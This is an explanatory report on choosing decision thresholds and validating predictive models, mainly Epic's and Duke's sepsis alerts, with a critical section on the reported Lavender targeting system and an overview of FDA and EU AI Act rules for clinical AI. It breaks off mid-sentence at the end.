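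Estimates like these are rough, and people can reasonably disagree about them. According to Wynants and colleagues, physicians' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, which matter more. Vickers and colleagues imagine one patient who has school-age children and wants to find any lethal cancer early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures and would accept a biopsy only at a higher risk. When there is time to talk, a doctor can tell patients their risk and let them choose. In an emergency ward, someone has to choose one threshold for everybody. The right threshold can also vary between hospitals using the same model. A false alarm does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays somebody else's treatment.

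### Default thresholds

Programmers often build classifiers with scikit-learn, a free software library. Its guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, separates estimating a probability, which is a statistical problem, from deciding what to do with it. If the programmer does not make that decision, the software applies a default cut-off, which is 0.5 for models that give probabilities. Scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* warns that this default may not suit the task.

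A programmer who leaves a cancer model's decision threshold at the library's default of 0.5 has treated a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. That is a value judgement hardly any doctor would defend, though the programmer may not know they have made it. The library's makers chose 0.5 without knowing what anyone would use it for, so the developer who ships a product with that setting and the hospital that switches it on have to justify it.

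Low thresholds need a justification too. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tests. It states that a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold, and about 2.3 times as much at 30%. A hospital's managers could discuss those ratios without knowing any statistics.

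### "Valid target" as a label and a score

In war, the outcome that matters is a legal status. Armed forces may lawfully attack members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities. No camera or phone records that status, so developers use something that can be recorded. A drone might use the shape of a tank or of a person carrying a rifle, and an intelligence system might use a person's calls, contacts and movements. Somebody then sets the score at which the system counts a match.

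These substitutes can fail even when the model recognises them perfectly. A soldier who is surrendering may look much like one who is fighting, but only the one fighting is a lawful target. Colijn and Podar note that the law or its interpretation can also change while the model stays the same.

The most disputed example is Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had used a model of that name to mark people in Gaza for attack. According to its sources, the model rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender used "positive unlabelled learning", in which developers label some known members, leave everyone else unlabelled, and train the model to find people who resemble the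 known members. The unlabelled group mixes civilians with undiscovered members, so the model has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

The criteria were reportedly loose in several ways. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar system without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Civilians fleeing bombardment also often change phones and addresses. A senior officer, "B.", said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. He also said that when they defined an operative more broadly, the system marked police officers and civil defence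 staff. Four sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. If that positive predictive value had held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list would have had no such affiliation. The true number could well be higher, because lowering a threshold usually lowers the positive predictive value. And if the checkers used the same loose definition as the trainers, they would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly marked.

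The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

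Much of the case against the military rests on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian ran a parallel report, but according to the copy in the AI Incident Database, all six gave their testimony to the same journalist, Yuval Abraham, so the report is not independent confirmation. The claim about civil defence workers in the training data and the account of officers lowering the threshold to find more targets each come from one source.

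The evidence that Israel had a model of this general kind is firmer. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. He said that the military had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people make the final decisions. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Human Rights Watch thinks he was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses any such system, but it does not establish how officers used the scores after October 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

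Human Rights Watch objects that the criteria in such a tool come from an algorithm rather than the laws of war. The algorithm does set the weight given to each feature, but if the reports are right, people decided who counted as an operative in the training data and lowered the threshold. Human Rights Watch also says that the owners, developers and users of such tools are responsible for their use.

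If the ratings were calibrated probabilities, the threshold formula implies that attacking only above 90% would treat a wrongful attack as nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone. Lowering the cut-off to 80% would more than halve that weight, to four times as bad. No public evidence shows that anyone calibrated Lavender's ratings. An officer also may not simply pick a ratio, because the law presumes that a person is a civilian, and military rules limit who may authorise force. An investigator could test both the officers' account and the military's against a dated record of each threshold change, who ordered it and how many wrongly marked people they expected.

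### Whether the prediction suits the decision at all

Coston and colleagues call a model *valid* if it predicts the quantity its users think it predicts. They suggest that the people planning a model check this by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future, writing down what they would ask it, and comparing those questions with the ones they can answer from the data.

Their main example is a child protection hotline, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. The staff would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm in the next year. The records show only whether someone called the hotline again or whether the authorities later removed the child from home. Repeat calls are more likely for poor families and families of colour, even when the danger to the child is the same. The records show removals only for investigated families.

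Past decisions also change outcomes. If an investigation led to help and the help worked, the family's record shows a good outcome. A model that learns from this record without allowing for the help will rate similar families as low risk, and staff will then screen out the families who would benefit most. Hospital records have the same problem, since some patients may have done well because nurses watched them closely.

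Ideally, the model for the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would predict how much a place would improve a patient's health. Neither costs nor chronic conditions measure this. Health systems assume, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That may often be true, but some very sick patients would not be helped by an extra nurse. Using a better label reduced the racial gap but did not show whether this assumption was correct.

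A prediction that suits one decision can be dangerous for another. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) presents a model that predicts death in hospital among patients in neurological intensive care. In a test on outside data, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. The study warns against using the high-risk threshold to limit or withdraw treatment. Doctors making that decision need to know what would happen if treatment continued, which a forecast based on how earlier patients fared does not show.

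A commander deciding on a strike needs to know whether the person is a lawful target at the moment of attack. A score for resemblance to known militants cannot establish that, however accurate it is. An analyst has to determine it using other evidence as well, so it matters a great deal whether analysts in Gaza carried out the independent checks that the IDF describes. +972 Magazine's sources said that for junior operatives they only confirmed that the target was a man.

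Coston and colleagues propose that everyone involved, including developers, buyers, front-line staff and members of the affected community, answer such questions in writing before development begins. An independent board could review the answers, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects. Coston and colleagues criticise existing checklists for assuming that the model will go ahead once someone has ticked every box. Their own proposal is an outline that they had not yet tested with practitioners, and they concede that reviewers would bring their own biases. Armed forces could not publish their answers in full, though a board with security clearance could read them. In either field, the board would need the authority to stop a project, because sometimes no available label comes close enough to what the decision-maker needs to know.

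## Validating the trained model before it is used

Validation can go through five stages, each of which answers something that the one before leaves open.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Whether the model learned a general pattern or only fitted its training cases | Performance anywhere else | Developer |
| External validation | Whether performance carries over to other places or times | Performance at the next hospital | Researchers with no stake in the product |
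| Local validation | Error rates and a suitable threshold for one site | Whether live data match past records | Deployer |
| Silent running | Number and timing of alerts in real conditions | How staff respond to them | Deployer, with the clinicians who will get the alerts |
| Trial of outcomes | Whether patients do better | Whether the benefit lasts or occurs elsewhere | Researchers independent of the developer |

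Few models go through all five tests. The developer has to run the held-out test, since nobody else has the training data. The best person to run the others is someone who gains nothing from a good result and is free to publish a bad one. A hospital's own staff can often do this, but the manager who argued for buying the model should not judge it.

### Held-out data and leakage

Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal if treated late. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, reports that the developers trained the network on 80% of a set of hospital records from 2014 and 2015 and kept the rest for validation and testing. The area under the curve was 0.882 on the internal validation cases and 0.943 on records from a different period.

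Held-out cases usually come from the same hospital as the training cases, so testing on them does not reveal flaws that both sets share. One such flaw is *leakage*, in which a model is tested with information it will not have in use. For example, if a developer randomly splits thousands of frames from a dozen drone flights, the test set will contain the same trucks as the training set, filmed a second earlier or later, and the model will look better than it is. Splitting the data by flight, or by patient in a hospital, avoids this.

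Data on clinicians' actions can also reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. A doctor who suspects sepsis takes blood cultures and starts antibiotics. If the model's inputs include those orders, it can score well by following the doctor's suspicion, which is no use as a warning. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one possible reason for the model's poor results.

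A tester can check for this kind of leakage by discarding every score produced after treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that did this with Epic's model. The area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released that model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a study that it called the first independent validation of the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The team examined 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's suggested range.

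| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of the gap probably arose because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing varies between hospitals, and that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time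 they recognise it. His team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US government's health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Dutta and colleagues note that another group, which did use diagnosis codes, obtained 0.83 for the same model.

Singh said that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though its analysis was not wrong. He was right about what matters, because hospitals buy warning systems to learn of cases their staff have not yet noticed. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

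Epic drew the opposite conclusion from the same number, saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one to reduce false alarms, and that each health system had to set its own. This advice is sound, but a higher threshold could only have increased the 1,709 missed cases.

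Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures, which were not available to outsiders. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported Singh's argument that Epic's modelling deserved extra scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which other developers' models run.

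### Net benefit

Whether a hospital should have switched the model on at a score of 6 depends on how it weighs 843 detected cases against 6,128 false alerts. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and N the number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk of sepsis at which assessing a patient is worthwhile. By the threshold formula, t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alert divided by the harm of a missed case. At t = 5%, this ratio is 1/19.

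For the Michigan patients, TP/N is 843/38,455, or 0.0219, and FP/N is 6,128/38,455, or 0.1594. Dividing 0.1594 by 19 and subtracting the result from 0.0219 gives a net benefit of about 0.014. This is equivalent to finding 14 septic patients in every 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The model must also have a higher net benefit than assessing everyone or sending no alerts, two policies that need no model.

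| Policy | t = 5% (a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm) | t = 10% (9 times as bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Assess everyone | 0.017 | −0.037 |
| Send no alerts | 0 | 0 |

At 5% the model fails, because assessing every patient would do more good. At 10% it narrowly passes. Calculating where the policies do equally well shows that the model is the best of the three if a missed case is between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital should assess everyone if the ratio is higher and leave the alerts off if it is lower.

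Even this may be too favorable to the model, since it counts all 843 detected cases as benefits. If an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics counts as needless, only 183 of the 6,971 alerts were useful, or one in 38. A missed case would then have to be about 37 times as bad as a needless alert for using the model to be better than not using it.

The same table of errors can therefore support opposite decisions. A hospital should agree on the ratio before it sees the results, because otherwise someone who wants the model to pass can look for a ratio that lets it.

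### Results from many hospitals

Michigan was only one academic centre, and a model that fails there may do well elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's models covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the average areas under the curve with Epic's own figures.

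| Epic model | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for the Deterioration Index was almost exactly right on average, but its figure for the end-of-life model was far too high. The averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. In one study of the sepsis model, results at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. For all five models, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation in results to real differences between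 sites rather than chance. They also warn that hospitals with disappointing results may not have published them, which would make the averages too high.

Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes the company as saying that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate locally.

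The reply is fair but incomplete. Epic released the second version in 2022, with a new type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis as the label. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. They found the new version clearly better, and this finding deserves some trust because Singh was on the team. On the same patients, the old model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers found, for each site, the score at which the model detected 60% of septic patients.

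| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to detect 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row matters because the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, when Epic advises against relying on the score if no blood count is available. At Michigan, detecting 60% of the remaining 70% of septic patients means detecting about 42% of all septic patients.

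The new version depends less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test for patients who may have sepsis), the area under the curve fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues tested the model at another hospital group and found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They nevertheless conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

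Sepsis Watch, which Duke built, offers the best evidence that a sepsis model can work at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and found areas under the curve from 0.906 to 0.960. Most of the researchers worked at Duke and others worked for the company Cohere Med, so a repeat by people with no connection to either would be more convincing. The results also don't show whether Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because the studies defined sepsis differently and used different patient groups.

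The Ohio department with the highest area under the curve had the least reliable alerts. With the threshold set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 16% of its alerts were correct, compared with 24% at the busiest department. Only 1% of its visits involved sepsis, compared with nearly 4% at the busiest department.

### Local validation

These differences between sites are why models need local validation. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected well under 60% of its septic patients, and the screen would not have shown that the others were being missed.

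A hospital can retrain Epic's newer model on its own records, and Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits. Retraining produces a different model, so the hospital must also validate that model locally, on visits that it did not use for retraining. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, retrained the model on visits from early 2023, and Dutta and colleagues tested the result on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024.

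The researchers checked the sepsis model's calibration, which many studies omit, and found it relatively poor. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high they set the threshold, fewer than half of the patients above it developed sepsis. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 5 percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of all patients had sepsis. Poor calibration does little harm if the hospital uses the score only as a trigger, not as a probability, and chooses the threshold from its own error table.

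At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's area under the curve was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, almost always without sepsis, and the model could easily rank those patients below the sick ones. The lower figure is a better guide for a hospital that wants alerts on its wards.

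The area under the curve can also hide a difference in who gets a warning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's newer model at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it locally. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Age group | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
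|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34–69 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model performs best for young patients as measured by the area under the curve, but at this threshold it misses two-thirds of young patients with sepsis and only a third of old ones. Wong and colleagues found no worrying differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was. However, they compared areas under the curve and typical scores, which do not directly show how many patients with sepsis the alert would miss in each group. A hospital could set a lower threshold for younger patients, but someone would have to justify the extra false alarms.

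Even a reassuring result is uncertain when it comes from a small group. In one of the four Ohio departments, the model had an area under the curve of 0.974 for Black patients, but Valan and colleagues had data on only 279 of their visits. If sepsis was as common among them as among the department's other patients, about five of those visits were sepsis cases.

A small hospital has too few cases to estimate a model's sensitivity precisely, even when it includes all its patients. Suppose its records contain 20 cases of sepsis and the model detects 12 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the true value could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 200 cases and 120 detected, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. If 3% of patients have sepsis, collecting 200 cases takes about 6,700 visits.

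Many hospitals skip local validation, partly because of the cost. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* that the hospitals least able to pay for it often serve the patients most at risk from a bad model. They want vendors to supply ready-made validation tools, and suggest that similar hospitals pool their data when cases are rare. They also question whether a hospital that cannot afford to evaluate a model safely should use one at all. A vendor's tool would be a great help, provided the hospital can choose the definition of sepsis itself. If the tool had come with Epic's original billing definition built in, every hospital using it would have reproduced the company's flattering result.

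### Silent running

In silent running, the model scores live patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. This tests what can't be tested on past records, such as whether laboratory results reach the model in time. It also prevents the scores from influencing the recorded diagnoses used to judge the model. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the alerts had gone live, and their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could have helped turn a false alarm into a recorded case. They found no rise in recorded sepsis, which is some reassurance. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, which is much easier before anyone depends on a model, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

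The silent test at Mass General Brigham showed that an alert at a score of 9 would detect 82% of septic patients, typically 3.4 hours ahead, and would flag one visit in five. Clinicians would need to assess about nine patients for each one with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also tested the same model on the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.89 with the definition used mainly in research, 0.94 with the one for rating hospitals and 0.85 with the one for public health statistics.

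The way testers count alerts can make an even greater difference. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most studies keep only the highest score for each patient. Tuttle and colleagues, whose test was also silent, did this and found an area under the curve of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hour whether sepsis developed in the next eight hours, the area under the curve dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

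A nurse's experience is closer to the second count, since she has to deal with each alert as it comes. Still, 0.62 may be too pessimistic for other hospitals. The Boston hospitals had not adapted the model to their patients. In the two larger studies, which used adapted versions, the figure was between 0.75 and 0.85 for individual scores judged over similar periods. More worrying for a hospital, the area under the curve fell to 0.53 when the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare staff. An early false alarm had often silenced a later, correct alert. A silent test should therefore include whatever muting rule the hospital plans to use.

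Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing. At the busiest Ohio department, a threshold of 0.1 would have produced 147 alerts a day and found nearly every case, while 0.6 would have produced 29 a day and found 84%. The staff who would answer the alerts should judge whether they can handle 29 a day.

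Silent trials have also been used outside sepsis. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a British project that at first hid the software's output from radiologists, then used the results to configure the system and write its safety documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals deploy these models, notes that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. Hospitals therefore have to decide for themselves how long to run one and what result would stop the project, and they should write both down before the trial starts.

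### A trial of outcomes

An accurate alert helps nobody if staff ignore it or would have treated the patient just as early without it. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that hospitals should test a model as they would test a treatment, by measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

There is little evidence so far that early warning tools improve patients' outcomes. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026), which summarises earlier reviews, finds that the scores identify patients at risk moderately well, but that evidence of better outcomes is limited and inconsistent. The Stanford study of its deterioration alert found fewer emergencies but no clear effect on deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of Epic's first sepsis model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by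 44% after the alert was turned on. They consider the result prone to bias, partly because an alert can lead staff to notice milder cases.

A made-up example shows how large that bias can be. Before the alert, a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis, and 20 of the patients die. With the alert on, staff also identify 50 mild cases that they would previously have recorded as something else, and one of those patients dies. The recorded death rate falls from 20% to 14%, although the alert has not prevented any deaths.

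Random assignment avoids this if the researchers compare all patients in each group, not just those with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis. A hospital might switch the alert on for half its patients, or introduce it ward by ward in random order. But the trial must be large. If 10% of septic patients die, a trial with a good chance of detecting a fall to 8% needs about 3,200 septic patients in each group, and more if it also includes patients without sepsis. MetroHealth, which treats about 1,850 septic patients a year, would need about three and a half years to reach 6,400.

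Neither of the two large 2026 studies of Epic's newer model measured its effect on deaths. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model. With that many customers, Epic can afford a trial more easily than any single hospital, and it could pay for one while leaving the design and analysis to researchers it does not employ.

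## How responsibility is divided in medicine

Suppose a company has trained a model that uses the vital signs and laboratory results in patients' records to warn of sepsis. The company wants to sell the model to a 60-bed hospital in Kansas and a university hospital in Munich. Someone should check the model before either hospital relies on it, and who has to do so depends largely on whether the law counts the model as a medical device.

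### What the FDA asks of a manufacturer

In the United States, a company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a device of moderate or high risk. It can get that permission by three main routes.

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already lawfully on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one for the same purpose |
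| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Safeguards such as specified tests and labels make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is reasonably safe and effective |

The sepsis company would probably seek 510(k) clearance by comparing its model with an early warning score that the FDA has already cleared. This route rarely requires a trial to test whether patients do better.

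The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft published in January 2025, is the most detailed guide to submitting a learned model for review. Under the draft, the manufacturer should explain where the training and test data came from, how it kept them apart and how it established the correct answer for each case. It should also report performance for different groups of patients and show that users understand the output. An appendix contains a sample model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

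The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. An earlier FDA agenda had put it on the lower-priority "B-list". Even the final version will only make recommendations, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. A hospital should therefore ask the maker of a cleared model which of the draft's recommendations it followed, because clearance doesn't show that it followed them all.

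FDA clearance is also weak evidence that a model will work well at a particular hospital. The manufacturer usually chooses the test sites, and FDA staff review the manufacturer's results but don't normally run the model themselves. Epic's newer sepsis model needed a much higher threshold at Emory than at Michigan to detect the same share of cases. A company could report good average performance across two such hospitals and recommend a threshold halfway between theirs that suited neither.

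### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a company that wants to retrain its model every year. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), offers an alternative. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

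The sepsis company's plan might let it retrain the model on a customer's records, provided the new version detects at least 60% of cases and at least 20% of its alerts are correct. Suppose retraining raises the share of cases detected to 66% but lowers the share of correct alerts to 17%. The company cannot release that version under the plan, even if the hospital would accept more false alarms to find more cases. It must train a version that meets both thresholds or make a new submission.

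Such limits protect patients only if the test is large enough. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 370 cases of sepsis. If 3% of patients have sepsis, the test needs more than 12,000 patients, or about five years of admissions at a hospital that admits 2,500 a year. For the Kansas hospital, the company would have to pool records from similar hospitals or accept a much less certain result.

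The FDA is responsible for the limits it agreed to, and the company for applying them. The hospital has to repeat its own tests for each update, because a threshold chosen for the old version may produce far more alerts with the new one. It therefore needs notice early enough to run those tests.

### Software outside FDA review

Some decision-support software is not legally a device at all. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The law firm Cooley summarises the conditions in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, software must meet all four:

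1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not have to rely primarily on them.

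Software that looks for cancer on chest X-rays fails the first condition. The fourth is the hardest for the sepsis model to meet. A nurse who sees only a score of 71 can't review its basis. If the screen also shows which results raised the score and by how much, the company can argue that she can review it, but an urgent alert leaves her little time. The FDA's earlier guidance, from 2022, also treated software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device.

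The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now exercise "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means that the agency could apply the device rules to such software but chooses not to.

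Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA was imposing conditions that Congress never wrote. The new version also has a weakness. The person who decides that only one recommendation is appropriate normally works for the developer, because companies judge for themselves whether their software is exempt. They can ask the FDA but don't have to.

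The FDA also made the change without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for such substantive revisions. It adds that the FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

| Software | FDA's position | Who checks the developer's evidence before use |
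|---|---|---|
| Model that reads scans | Device | FDA, and the hospital if it chooses |
| Decision support that meets all four conditions | Not a device | The hospital, if anyone |
| Tool that gives the only appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions | No enforcement of device rules | The hospital, if anyone |
| Scheduling or billing model | Not a device | The hospital, if anyone |
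| Model that a hospital builds for its own patients | Unsettled | The hospital that built it |

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies health record software, found that half of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had built their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks it wrong either to regulate them as commercial devices or to leave them unregulated. A middle course makes sense because these hospitals have the data and staff to validate a model properly. They would still be judging their own work, so the rules should require an outside reviewer.

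A model's popularity is no sign that a regulator has examined it, as Epic's Deterioration Index shows.

### Companies and hospitals in the European Union

To sell its model in Munich, the company needs a CE mark under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls in class IIa, the second of four main risk levels, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. At these levels, the company's evidence must be examined by a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. The regulation has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

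The EU's AI Act treats a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The Act adds duties and divides them between the developer, which it calls the *provider*, and the hospital, which it calls the *deployer*.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test on relevant, sufficiently representative data | Ensure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose |
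| Performance | State the system's accuracy and limits in the instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign overseers with the necessary training and authority |
| After deployment | Collect performance data and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may be dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months |

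A deployer has no express duty to test the model on its own past patients before using it. The Munich hospital could follow the instructions, appoint a well-trained overseer and still not know how many of its septic patients the model misses. The required monitoring should eventually reveal this, but only after some patients have gone without a warning.

A deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes a system's purpose so that the new use is high-risk, or makes a substantial modification that the provider's original assessment did not cover. A hospital that retrains a model on its own records should get the provider's written confirmation that the assessment covered such retraining. Otherwise the hospital may take on the provider's duties without realising it.

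Under the device regulation, the Munich hospital may build and use its own model without a CE mark, subject to conditions. It must show that no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level, and it may not pass the model to another legal entity. This rule is clearer than the American position, though the first condition becomes harder to meet as more companies sell sepsis models.

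None of the AI Act duties in the table applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI in medical devices a year later. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. The new dates are:

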